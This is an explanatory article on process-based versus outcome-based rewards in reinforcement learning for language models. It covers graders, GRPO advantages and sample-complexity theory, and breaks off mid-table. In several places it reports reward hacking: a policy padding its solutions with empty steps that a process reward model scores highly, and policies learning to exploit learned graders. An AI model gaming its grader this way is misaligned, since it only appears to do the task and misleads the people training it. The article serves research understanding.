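# Process-based versus outcome-based reward in reinforcement learning for language models: why the better choice varies by task

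## What the two rewards grade

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a language model attempts many problems and an algorithm makes its better-scoring attempts more likely. An outcome-based reward depends only on the final answer or result, while a process-based reward depends on grades for the intermediate steps. Both apply to tasks that take several steps of reasoning, such as mathematics, logic and programming. Researchers have compared them since at least 2022, with conflicting results.

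A school word problem shows the difference. Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person eat? Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, give a solution in three steps:

1. 4 × 2 = 8, so Beth bakes 8 dozen cookies.
2. 8 × 12 = 96, so she has 96 cookies.
3. 96 ÷ 16 = 6, so each person eats 6.

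An outcome reward compares the final answer, 6, with the answer key and gives the whole solution one score. A process reward scores each line. The two can disagree when the model makes a mistake. If the model uses 10 for a dozen, it gets 80 cookies and answers 5, so the outcome reward is 0 although the first line was right. If it multiplies 8 by 12 because "a week has twelve days", the reasoning in the second line is wrong, but the outcome reward is 1 because the answer is still 6.

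| Attempt | Final answer | Outcome reward | Step grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 6 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| A dozen taken as 10 | 5 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A week taken as twelve days | 6 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |

The last step in each of the two faulty rows gets a zero by convention. It divides 80 by 16 correctly but uses a wrong number from an earlier step, so a grader could pass it. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, count every step after the first major mistake as incorrect. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, stop grading at the first mistake to keep the comparison with the outcome method fair. On a wrong solution, the step grades then add only the location of the error to what the outcome grade already shows.

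The model being trained is called the *policy*. It takes the problem and the steps so far and gives probabilities for the next step. Because the policy samples from those probabilities, it can solve the same problem differently each time. One complete attempt is a *rollout*, and the *trace* is the written sequence of steps in a rollout, up to and including the answer. Uesato and colleagues treat each line of text as a *step*, which suits school arithmetic, but longer and looser reasoning has no such obvious places to divide it. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, abandoned process rewards early in its development and cited the difficulty of defining a step as one reason.

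The *reward* is the number that training tries to raise. Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so the reward has to be assigned to particular tokens. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines the outcome reward as 1 on the last token of a correct response and 0 on every other token. If the solution to Beth's problem runs to 60 tokens, the first 59 get 0 whatever they contain. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes a process version that scores the last token of each step, so the three steps in Beth's solution give scores to three of the 60 tokens.

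These definitions combine three choices that a designer can make separately: what the grader judges, who the grader is, and when the policy receives the score. Papers that use the word "process" often differ on at least one of these choices.

### What the grader judges

The answer is the simplest thing to judge. A grader can also judge whether each step is correct, or how likely the policy is to reach the right answer from that step.

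A step's correctness does not determine the model's chance of reaching the right answer. In a problem about how many cookies each person eats, "A week has seven days" is true but may do nothing to help solve it. A model that writes 8 × 12 = 86 has made an error, but its chance of success may remain high if it usually rechecks its multiplication. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that step labels like those Lightman and colleagues collected record whether a step is correct, not necessarily whether the model is on the right path. The labelling scheme partly allowed for this difference, since annotators could mark a step neutral if it was technically valid but a poor suggestion.

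Other graders directly estimate the chance that a solution will succeed. For example, Math-Shepherd labels each step by having a model finish the solution from that step several times and checking the final answers. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) notes that this amounts to training a *value model*, the usual name in reinforcement learning for a predictor of future reward. Researchers still call both kinds of grader process reward models.

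Even hand labels can mix whether a step is true with whether it helps reach the solution. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake, which they defined as either a false statement or a step that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution.

### Who does the judging

In recent work, a *verifier* is usually a fixed program that checks an answer or a step. Checking an answer may only require comparing two numbers. A program can also grade steps if someone has written a reference solution. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, give a step one point when its calculation matches one in the reference solution and zero otherwise. Under that rule, the attempt with the twelve-day week would get full marks because its three calculations are all in the reference. A sound solution that began with 2 × 12 = 24 cookies per batch would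 lose a point because that calculation is not in the reference. The program applies the rule exactly, but the rule measures agreement with one worked solution. That agreement is close to correctness for easy arithmetic and further from it for problems that can be solved in several ways.

People can judge reasoning that no program can, but labeling it takes a lot of work. Uesato and colleagues collected labels for 1,560 solutions, with 9,856 steps in total. Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions.

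Researchers train a model to imitate human judgement so that a person doesn't have to grade every rollout. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) scores a whole solution, usually by its chance of being correct. Cobbe and colleagues built the original ORM. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by its final answer alone, and trained a second model to predict the label. They called that model a verifier, which still causes confusion. A *process reward model* (PRM) scores each step, and its training labels may come from people, programs or sampled continuations. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that a PRM is a learned model rather than a ground-truth check, so its scores can be biased, and a policy can learn to exploit them.

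Lambert remarks that the literature uses the name ORM in several senses. In *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*, Pan, Lialin and colleagues (2023) trained their ORM to predict whether a solution contains an incorrect step, so its single score grades the reasoning. It would reject the solution with the twelve-day week, which an ORM in the sense of Cobbe and colleagues would learn to accept. Lightman and colleagues tested both kinds of outcome supervision, one based on the final answer and the other on a large PRM's verdict on the whole solution. The second picked correct solutions noticeably more often.

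### When the score arrives

Step grades can be combined into a single reward for the whole attempt. In Pan and colleagues' PRM-Avg, a PRM scores every step, the trainer averages the scores, and the policy receives the average at the last token. Palandye and colleagues likewise reduce the step grades for each rollout to one number, the share of steps that are correct. For the attempt that took a dozen as 10, the grades 1, 0, 0 become a reward of one third.

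That number is still more informative than the outcome reward's zero, because it ranks a failure with a good beginning above a failure without one. But it no longer shows where in the rollout the fault lies. The correct first line and the faulty second line receive the same credit, which is why Liu and colleagues object to such schemes. The result also depends on how the step scores are merged. If a PRM scores three steps 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, their average is 0.67, their product 0.16, their minimum 0.2 and their maximum 0.9, so the same solution can look decent, poor or excellent. Pan and colleagues tried all four methods and found that the policy's final accuracy depended strongly on the choice.

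A reward model can also be trained only on final answers and still score every step, as Uesato and colleagues' ORM does. Some later methods train an ORM and turn its internal probabilities into a reward for every token. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) calls this an "implicit" process reward.

| Reward | What the grader judges | Who judges | When the score arrives |
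|---|---|---|---|
| Standard outcome reward | Final answer | Verifier | End of the rollout |
| "ORM" of Pan and colleagues | Whether any step is wrong | Model trained on human step labels | End of the rollout |
| "PRM-Avg" of Pan and colleagues | Correctness of each step, averaged | Model trained on human step labels | End of the rollout |
| Process reward of Palandye and colleagues | Match of each calculation with a reference, averaged | Verifier | End of the rollout |
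| Process supervision in *DeepSeekMath* | Each step | PRM | End of each step |

Comparing PRM-Avg or the reward of Palandye and colleagues with an outcome reward therefore tests a change in what the grader judges. The timing of the reward stays the same, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether grading each step immediately would help.

### Choosing a solution and training a policy

A grader can be used to select solutions or to train a model, and success in one use does not guarantee success in the other. In *best-of-N* selection, also called reranking, a fixed model writes N solutions and the grader picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the scores change the model that writes the solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately studied only reranking, not policy training. Choosing among many solutions per problem, their PRM picked a correct one for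 78 percent of a set of competition problems and clearly beat their ORM. This is strong evidence about which grader selects better, but only indirect evidence about which reward trains better.

Reranking uses only the order of the scores, whereas training also depends on the gaps between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model can order every pair of outputs correctly and still train a policy extremely slowly. This happens when the scores barely differ across the outputs that the policy is likely to write. For example, a grader might give 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 to three typical solutions and give extreme scores only to solutions that the policy almost never produces. It would pick the best of the three, but each update would barely change the policy. Training speed depends on the variance of the reward under the current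 policy, so the same grader can work well for training one model and poorly for another. The proofs assume exact gradients, which real training only estimates from samples, but the experiments, on models of up to 8 billion parameters, are consistent with them. The experiments used preference data from general assistant training and did not test step grades.

Training also exposes the grader to solutions that its test never contained. When Cobbe and colleagues used their grader for reranking, accuracy rose as it chose from more samples, up to about 400, and then began to fall, which they attributed to solutions that fool the grader. A fixed model produces such solutions only by accident, whereas a policy in training becomes more likely to write whatever scored well before. In the experiments of *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), a policy trained on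 PRM scores learned to fill its solutions with short, empty steps that the PRM rated highly, and its accuracy did not improve.

A grader's usefulness also depends on whether the correct answer is already known. An ORM's estimate of correctness is useful when a user asks a new question, because there is no known answer to check against. During training, the correct answer is usually known. The same 2024 work found that models trained with added learned rewards could perform worse than models rewarded only for correct answers, and suggested that an ORM adds little once the true result is known.

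Uesato and colleagues found the opposite. When they started from a model that had seen only a few worked examples, training against an ORM produced wrong final answers on 13.8 percent of problems, compared with 16.6 percent for training directly on answer correctness. Their training method may explain part of the difference. It sampled 96 solutions per problem, kept the one that the ORM scored highest, and trained the policy to imitate it. This gives the policy less opportunity to exploit the ORM's errors than an algorithm that continually optimizes for a higher score.

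### The test problems and the open question

Most of the early comparisons used two collections of problems, GSM8K and MATH. GSM8K, released by Cobbe and colleagues, holds about 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Palandye and colleagues found that three quarters of its test problems need four steps or fewer. MATH, introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), holds 12,500 high-school competition problems in five levels of difficulty. A program can check their final answers by exact match. Neither collection is hard for the strongest current models. Vals AI stopped testing new models on its *MATH 500* leaderboard (2026), which uses a 500-problem version of MATH, after the top score reached 96.4 percent. Both collections are still useful for comparing rewards on smaller models.

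Trials disagree about which reward produces the better policy. Pan and colleagues found that it depended on the dataset. Their best PRM-based reward raised accuracy on GSM8K and lowered it on MATH, while their ORM did the reverse. Some researchers propose that the better choice depends on the structure of the task. In an early rule of thumb of this kind, Uesato and colleagues suggested rewarding outcomes where there is a reliable and complete measure of success, and rewarding the process elsewhere.

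## How each reward changes the model

After each batch of rollouts, the training algorithm uses the rewards to adjust the model's parameters, making some tokens more likely in the contexts where they appeared and others less likely. The same algorithm can use either outcome or process rewards, but the choice affects which tokens become more or less likely, and by how much.

### The policy gradient

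Most of these algorithms are versions of the *policy gradient*. The algorithm samples a rollout and changes the parameters so that each token in it becomes more probable, in proportion to how well things went afterwards. If they went badly, the sign flips and the token becomes less probable. For a problem q and a rollout with tokens o₁, o₂ and so on:

gradient = average over rollouts of Σₜ Aₜ · ∇ log π(oₜ | q, o₁ … oₜ₋₁)

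Here π is the policy's probability for token t, given the problem and the earlier tokens, and ∇ log π is the direction of parameter change that increases log π fastest. Aₜ is the *advantage*, which measures how much better the rollout did than the average expected in the same situation. The reward enters the formula only through Aₜ, so the choice between process and outcome reward affects the update only by changing each token's advantage.

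*Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Xi, Chen et al., 2024) uses the *return* in place of the advantage in the formula. The return is the sum of all rewards from a token onward, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor. It excludes earlier rewards because the token cannot have caused them. Subtracting the expected return gives the advantage. With the advantage, a wrong rollout with a reward of 0 makes its tokens less likely, whereas with the return alone it would produce no update.

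Suppose that on the last line of the cookie problem, after "96 ÷ 16 =", the policy gives 6 a probability of 0.7 and 5 a probability of 0.3, and writes 5. An update with an advantage of −1 and a step size of 0.5, applied directly to the logits, lowers the probability of 5 to about 0.18 and raises that of 6 to about 0.82. The update uses no information about 6, whose probability rises only because the two must sum to one. With many candidate tokens, the lost probability would spread over all the others, including wrong ones.

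The formula acts only on tokens that the policy wrote, so training mainly makes some existing behaviours more common. Consistent with this, *DeepSeekMath* reports that reinforcement learning on a model with 7 billion parameters raised the accuracy of a majority vote among its samples, but not the chance that at least one sample was right. The paper concludes that training made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, but adds that its narrow set of questions and simple sampling method may partly explain the result.

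### GRPO step by step

The older standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), estimates the advantage with a value model, which is usually about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model and compares several solutions to the same problem:

1. The policy writes a group of solutions to one problem. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per problem.
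2. A verifier or reward model scores each solution.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. The result is the advantage.
4. The algorithm raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one.

With an outcome reward, every token t in solution i gets the same advantage:

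Aᵢ,ₜ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

If 8 of 16 solutions are right, each right solution gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. If only one is right, it gets +3.87 and each wrong solution gets −0.26, so a rare success moves the policy much more than a common one. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the reward contributes nothing to the update. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) leaves out the division by the standard deviation, so the single success would get +0.94 and each failure −0.06.

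With a process reward, the algorithm pools the PRM's step grades for the whole group and normalises each one by their common mean and standard deviation. It then adds up the normalised grades from the token's own step to the end of the solution:

Aᵢ,ₜ = sum of the normalised grades of solution i, from the step containing t onward

All the tokens in a step share the same advantage, but it can differ between steps and change sign partway through a solution.

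GRPO also limits each update, whichever reward it uses. *Clipping* removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once it has changed by a set proportion since sampling. With a limit of 20 percent, a rewarded token that started at 0.30 gets no further push above 0.36. A separate penalty grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy of the model. The objective in *DeepSeekMath* also averages over the tokens of each solution, so a wrong solution of 600 tokens gets the same total push as a wrong solution of 60, but each token gets a tenth as much.

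*A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of training methods, lists GRPO's single score per solution as a limitation because one score makes it hard to assign credit to particular tokens. The limitation comes from combining GRPO with an outcome reward. PPO can give tokens different advantages even when only the final answer is rewarded, because its value model predicts the chance of success at every token. That prediction is difficult in practice. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that a model reasoning at length often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so a partial solution is a poor guide to the final reward.

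They also compared the two algorithms on MATH. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the usual setting of λ, which controls how much PPO relies on its value model's intermediate predictions. When they set λ to 1, which gives those predictions less weight and the actual final reward more, PPO nearly caught up. At least in that test, the extra detail from the value model did not help.

### Two solutions under both rewards

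Suppose a group contains only two solutions to the cookie problem. Solution A correctly finds 8 dozen and then 96 cookies, but then divides 96 by 16 and gets 5. Its step grades are 1, 1, 0 and its answer is wrong. Solution B is the earlier attempt with the twelve-day week, which still gets 6. This time the grader judges each line on its own and marks the final division correct, so the step grades are 1, 0, 1.

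The outcome rewards are 0 for A and 1 for B, so their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1 for every token in A and +1 for every token in B.

For the process reward, the six step grades have a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.47. Normalising turns a pass into +0.71 and a fail into −1.41, so solution A's grades become +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41. Adding each step's grade to those of the steps after it gives −1.41 for step 3, −0.71 for step 2 and 0 for step 1. The same calculation for solution B gives +0.71 for step 3, −0.71 for step 2 and 0 for step 1.

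| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: step grade | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A: advantage from outcome reward | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| A: advantage from process reward | 0 | −0.71 | −1.41 |
| B: step grade | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B: advantage from outcome reward | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B: advantage from process reward | 0 | −0.71 | +0.71 |

The process reward puts its heaviest penalty on A's faulty division. It also lowers the probability of B's twelve-day week, which the outcome reward raises. But it penalises A's second step, which was correct, for the error that followed. That step gets the same advantage as B's faulty second step, because each solution has one pass and one fail from that point on, and their order doesn't affect the sum.

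Larger samples correct some of these misjudgements. Both solutions open with the same line, 4 × 2 = 8. Under the outcome reward, the −1 in A and the +1 in B cancel if the solutions are equally long, so the line's probability doesn't change. Over many rollouts, a line that appears more often in right solutions than in wrong ones becomes more probable. An outcome reward can therefore reinforce useful steps without grading any of them, though it may need many rollouts.

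The sound and unsound versions of step 2 both lead to 96 cookies, so they lead to the right answer equally often and the outcome reward treats them alike. More rollouts would therefore not teach the policy that a week has seven days. With the process reward, more rollouts would separate the two versions. If a slip in the division is equally likely after either one, its effect averages out, and the sound version ends up ahead by the difference between a pass and a fail, which is 2.12 in this group. The penalty on A's second step is therefore mostly sampling noise.

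The algorithm could avoid that noise by giving each step only its own normalised grade. The steps in Solution A would then get +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41, which is how a teacher would want them marked. But a step can be true and still commit the solver to a method that won't work, in which case only later steps would get bad grades. Adding those later grades to the earlier step's own grade lets the algorithm penalise the choice that led to them.

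The discount factor offers a compromise. If each grade's weight halves with every step away from the token, A's steps get +0.71, 0 and −1.41, and B's get +0.18, −1.06 and +0.71. A's sound second step is no longer penalised, and B's unsound second step clearly is. The right discount depends on how far a step's consequences reach, which differs between a chain of separate calculations and a proof that depends on its opening idea.

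### How the number of steps changes the total

Adding up grades creates another difficulty, because the total depends on how many steps there are. Consider a group of three solutions to another problem, graded by a PRM. Solution C has three sound steps, each scored 0.9. Solution D makes the same argument in six sound steps, also scored 0.9 each. Solution E has six steps, five scored 0.9 and one scored 0.2. A trainer who wants one reward for each solution could combine the scores in any of these ways:

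| Solution | Sum | Average | Product | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: three sound steps | 2.7 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| D: six sound steps | 5.4 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| E: six steps, one bad | 4.7 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The sum ranks the flawed solution E above the sound solution C because E is longer. Training on this sum would reinforce longer solutions, and a policy could raise its reward by adding safe but useless steps.

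C and D get the same average score. One bad step still lowers the average less in a six-step solution than in a three-step one, so padding a solution with extra steps can reduce the penalty for a mistake.

The product has the opposite bias, so training favours solutions with few steps. Every score below 1 reduces the product, so D gets less than C for the same argument. But if the scores are accurate and independent probabilities that each step is correct, their product is the probability that the whole solution is correct.

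The minimum reinforces solutions whose worst step is comparatively good, whatever their length. If a solution already has one very bad step, a second equally bad step doesn't lower the reward, and fixing only one of them doesn't raise it. The maximum rewards a solution for its single best step. In this group it gives all three solutions the same reward, so comparing them would give GRPO no training signal. If the grader only passes or fails steps, the product and the minimum both give a solution 1 if every step passes and 0 otherwise.

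The process version of GRPO normalises the grades before it adds them, which removes part of the problem. In this group, a score of 0.9 becomes +0.27 and a score of 0.2 becomes −3.74. The first step of E gets the sum of all E's normalised grades, −2.41, which is well below the +0.80 for the first step of C. But the first step of D gets +1.60, twice as much as C's, for an equally sound argument. This happens because each step's grade raises the advantage of every earlier step if it is above the group's average and lowers it if it is below. Averaging over tokens only narrows the gap between D and C. If all steps are equally long, the average advantage per token is 0.94 in D and 0.53 in C.

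When a PRM's step scores estimate the chance of reaching the right answer, adding them up counts the same expected success several times. Rewarding each step by the change in the estimate avoids this. If the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and then to 0.9, the rewards add up to 0.4, and the total would be the same if that progress were split into ten smaller steps.

### DeepSeek's comparison and its later models

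*DeepSeekMath* compared the two versions of GRPO in 2024 by training a 1.3-billion-parameter model and testing it on GSM8K and MATH. The process version did better on both. The paper shows the results as training curves and gives no figures for the gaps, so its text doesn't tell us how much step grades helped.

Both versions of GRPO used scores from reward models trained on labels that came from checking final answers. The outcome version therefore relied on a model's estimate of correctness even though the true answers were available. The experiment is evidence that step-level scores can beat a single score when both come from trained reward models. It did not compare step-level scores with an exact answer check in GRPO.

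The comparison also included online rejection sampling, a simpler method that checks answers exactly and trains the policy to imitate its own correct solutions. Both versions of GRPO performed better. This result does not show that a learned grader is better than an exact check, because online rejection sampling also reinforces all correct solutions equally and never penalises wrong ones.

DeepSeek dropped step grading for its main reasoning models. It trained *DeepSeek-R1* by rewarding correct final answers. A program checked each answer against a reference or, for code, ran it on test cases. DeepSeek used no learned reward model on reasoning tasks, for either outcomes or steps. According to the paper, policies learn to exploit such models during large-scale training, and retraining the models takes computing power and complicates the process. These reasons apply to learned graders in general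 and do not contradict the earlier finding that detailed scores can help when the grader stays reliable.

The first model trained this way, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, raised its accuracy from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its solutions grew much longer, and it began to recheck its work and try other approaches, although the training did not reward either directly. An outcome reward can reinforce such behaviour because it credits the whole trace, including mistakes that the model later corrects. A process reward that fails every step after the first mistake would penalise the correction along with the error.

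These models were rewarded for how they presented their reasoning as well as for outcomes. R1-Zero earned a reward for putting its reasoning between the required tags. When the developers trained R1, they added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, because R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese. The language reward slightly lowered performance, but they kept it because it made the reasoning easier to read. Neither the tag reward nor the language reward checks whether a reasoning step is sound.

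*DeepSeek-V3.2* kept a rule-based outcome reward for reasoning and for *agent* tasks, in which the model uses tools such as a search engine, and added a penalty for length. Proofs often have no final number to check, so Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to read a whole proof, list its faults and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. The policy's reward combined this score with a measure, weighted at about a quarter, of how accurately the policy assessed its own proof. The grader examines the reasoning, but GRPO still uses one number per attempt, so a single gap in a long proof lowers the advantage of every token in it.

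*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar division by task. DeepSeek used GRPO to train specialist models for different subjects, with rule-based verifiers or test cases for tasks whose results were easy to check. For tasks that were hard to check, the policy also served as the grader and scored attempts against written criteria. DeepSeek then combined the specialists' abilities in one final model through *distillation*, in which one model learns to imitate others. For V3.2, it had used a mixed round of reinforcement learning instead.

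## How much information a final grade loses

With an outcome reward, GRPO learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all fail. How often that happens depends on how many steps the task takes and how reliably the policy gets each one right.

### How rare success becomes

Suppose a problem takes 8 steps, the policy gets each step right with probability 0.7, and any mistake makes the final answer wrong. A rollout then succeeds with probability 0.7⁸, or about 6 percent. In a group of 8 rollouts, all 8 fail about 62 percent of the time, so most groups provide no training signal even though the policy gets most steps right. If the policy gets each step right with probability 0.95, a rollout succeeds about 66 percent of the time and nearly every group contains both successes and failures.

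| Chance of getting a step right | Steps | Rollouts that succeed | Groups of 8 with both successes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8 | 5.8% | 38% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 17% | 77% |
| 0.95 | 8 | 66% | 96% |
| 0.99 | 8 | 92% | 47% |
| 0.7 | 16 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| 0.95 | 56 | 5.7% | 37% |

The success rate falls exponentially with the number of steps. A policy that gets 95 percent of steps right completes a 56-step task about as often as a 70 percent policy completes an 8-step task. Sampling more rollouts per problem helps only up to a point. With 64 rollouts, the 70 percent policy would fail on all of them only 2 percent of the time on an 8-step task, but 81 percent of the time on a 16-step task.

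Raising the chance of getting each step right from 0.7 to 0.8 nearly triples the success rate on 8 steps, so outcome training is hardest at the start and can speed up as the model improves. At 0.99, more than half of the groups contain no failure and again provide no training signal. A process reward would not help there, because under these assumptions a group without wrong answers has no wrong steps either.

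Step grades help even when every answer in a group is wrong, because the rollouts still contain both good and bad steps. Information is measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. If a policy gets each step right with probability 0.7, the final grade carries about 0.3 bits per rollout, because it is nearly always "wrong". The position of the first mistake, if there is one, carries about 2.8 bits. At a probability of 0.95, the figures are 0.9 and 1.9 bits. Step grades therefore give about nine times as much information as the final grade for the weaker policy, but only about twice as much for the stronger one.

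These figures apply when the steps are equally hard and independent and the model can't recover from a mistake. A model that rechecks its work will succeed more often than the formula predicts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls outcome rewards *sparse*, in contrast to the denser feedback of process rewards.

### Recovering step rewards from totals

A single final grade carries little information, but a large collection of them may reveal much more. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) studied how many more rollouts a learner needs under outcome supervision than under process supervision. They considered *offline* learning, where the learner has a fixed set of rollouts from an older policy and cannot collect new ones. At each of H steps, the policy is in some *state*, takes an *action*, and earns a reward that depends only on the state and the action.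 The data include the reward for every step under process supervision, but only the sum of those rewards under outcome supervision.

A two-step example shows why sums can be enough. The policy chooses A or B, then C or D. The data contain three rollouts: A then C scored 0.9, A then D scored 0.7, and B then C scored 0.5. So D is worth 0.2 less than C, and B is worth 0.4 less than A. B then D would therefore score 0.3, although that rollout isn't in the data.

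Different individual rewards can produce the same totals. For example, adding 0.1 to both A and B and subtracting 0.1 from both C and D leaves every total unchanged, so the best policy stays the same. With ten steps and two options at each, there are 1,024 possible rollouts, and eleven well-chosen totals are enough to calculate the rest.

Jia and colleagues use *least squares* to do this with many states and actions. The learner starts with a set of candidate reward functions, each of which gives a reward for every action in every state. It picks the candidate r whose sums come closest to the recorded totals R:

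minimise, over the candidates r: the sum over all rollouts of (r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H) − R)²

The learner fits the rewards on half of the data and uses them to fill in the missing step rewards in the other half. It can then pass that half to any offline algorithm that expects process rewards.

### Coverage

The fitted rewards will predict totals well for rollouts like those in the data. But the goal is to find a better policy, which will behave differently. *Coverage* describes how well the old data represent what another policy would do. State-action coverage is measured by the largest ratio between how often the new and old policies take a given action in a given state. Trajectory coverage uses the same measure for whole rollouts, which reinforcement learning theory calls trajectories. A smaller ratio means better coverage for both.

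The state-action ratio can be far smaller than the trajectory ratio. Suppose the old policy chooses at random between two actions at each of 30 steps, the new policy always takes the first action, and the state is the step number. The new policy takes the first action twice as often as the old one at every step, so the state-action ratio is 2. But the old policy has a one in 2³⁰ chance of producing the new policy's rollout, so the trajectory ratio is over a billion. The old data therefore have plenty of evidence about each action, but almost certainly no example of the full sequence.

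The conventional view was that outcome supervision suffers from the larger ratio. Jia and colleagues proved that the smaller one is enough. Their Theorem 1 concerns the gap between a policy's true expected total and the total that the fitted rewards predict. With probability at least 1 − δ, this gap is at most a constant times

√( H³ · C · log(M/δ) / n )

Here C is the state-action ratio, M is the number of candidate reward functions and n is the number of rollouts. Halving the error requires four times as many rollouts. If the task doubles in length while C and M stay the same, keeping the error fixed requires up to eight times as many. The required number of rollouts therefore grows polynomially with the horizon H, whereas it could double with every added step if it scaled with the trajectory ratio.

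The proof has to account for errors that cancel. The fitted rewards might overrate an early action by 0.3 and underrate a later one by 0.3, so that the total is right, but a new policy could take the overrated action without the underrated one. The proof assumes that what happens after a state depends only on that state, not on how the policy got there. If the old policy often passes through a state, the same later steps follow many different beginnings. Those steps can cancel the errors in all the beginnings only if the errors are nearly equal, so the accumulated error at that state must be nearly the same however the policy arrived. The new policy visits the less common states at most C times as often as the old policy did, so it too passes mostly through frequently visited states, and its total error stays small.

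Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, show that when the total reward is the sum of the step rewards, outcome supervision needs H times as many rollouts as process supervision, where H is the number of steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. No algorithm can avoid this increase. An 8-step task would need roughly eight times as many.

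### When one mistake ruins the answer

These results assume that the outcome is a sum of step rewards. In the 8-step calculation, it was a product, which is 1 if every step succeeded and 0 otherwise. Ren and Xie proved that learning from such an outcome can take exponentially many rollouts, even with deterministic transitions and a state-action ratio of at most 2.

A lock with 30 two-way switches, for example, opens about once in a billion random tries, and a failed try scores 0 whether one switch is wrong or twenty are. Under Ren and Xie's bound, a learner needs at least 2²⁸ rollouts, or about 270 million, to get within one eighth of the best possible success rate on the hardest 30-step problem of this kind. With a grade for each switch, the learner could work out the combination from a single try.

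A mathematics problem with one checkable answer is closer to the lock than to a sum. But the lock overstates the difficulty of most training, because a language model does not choose its steps at random and some wrong steps do no harm. Ren and Xie also found conditions under which learning from outcomes that are not sums still has polynomial complexity. Roughly, the final score has to preserve enough of the differences between the step rewards.

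### Advantages and Q-values as step rewards

A learner can compute step rewards from outcomes if it can restart a rollout from any step and run it to the end. The *Q-value* of a step is the expected final reward if the policy takes that step and a chosen reference policy then finishes the task. Math-Shepherd's step labels are estimates of this kind. The step's advantage is its Q-value minus the expected final reward before the step.

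Jia and colleagues proved that when the advantages of any reference policy are used as the process reward, the policy with the highest total advantage also earns the highest true reward. Using Q-values instead does not guarantee this. Their counterexample can be described as a solver choosing between two methods, B and C, and then carrying out the chosen method carefully or carelessly. The reference policy chooses B and always finishes carelessly.

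| Rollout | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, careful | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| B, careless | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| C, careful | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| C, careless | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

A careless solver does better with C, so choosing C has a Q-value of 1/2. The Q-value of the next step counts that expected reward again. A policy that maximised the sum of Q-values would therefore choose C and get 2/3, although B would have given it 1. The advantages add up to the true reward minus the reference policy's average reward, which here is 0. A poor reference policy shifts every policy's expected total by the same amount, so it doesn't change their ranking.

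The counterexample shows that Q-values can mislead, not that they usually do. It also assumes that the trainer adds them up, so it does not apply to other methods, such as using only the lowest step score. The guarantee for advantages concerns which policy is best, not how fast training finds it, and the loss that estimation errors can cause grows with the number of steps. If the reference policy fails from every unfinished solution, every advantage before the last step is zero, and the process reward is no denser than the outcome reward. Some training methods already use advantages as step rewards, so the choice of reference policy matters in practice.

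### When the learner has to explore

The offline theorem assumes that the data contain good actions. In online learning, the policy has to find them through its own rollouts. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for this setting that learns from outcome feedback. It needs only about H times as many rollouts as a comparable algorithm with step rewards, provided that some single mix of data would cover every policy under consideration. But the paper also gives a two-step problem in which outcome feedback needs exponentially more rollouts than step rewards.

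In that problem, the learner looks for a hidden direction in d-dimensional space. It picks a direction from a long list, and this choice determines the average reward for both steps. Let x be the cosine of the angle between the chosen direction and the hidden one. This cosine is 1 for an exact match and at most 2/3 for every other direction on the list. As x rises, the step 1 reward rises and the step 2 reward falls by the same amount. An exact match also earns a small bonus.

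| x | Step 1 reward | Step 2 reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
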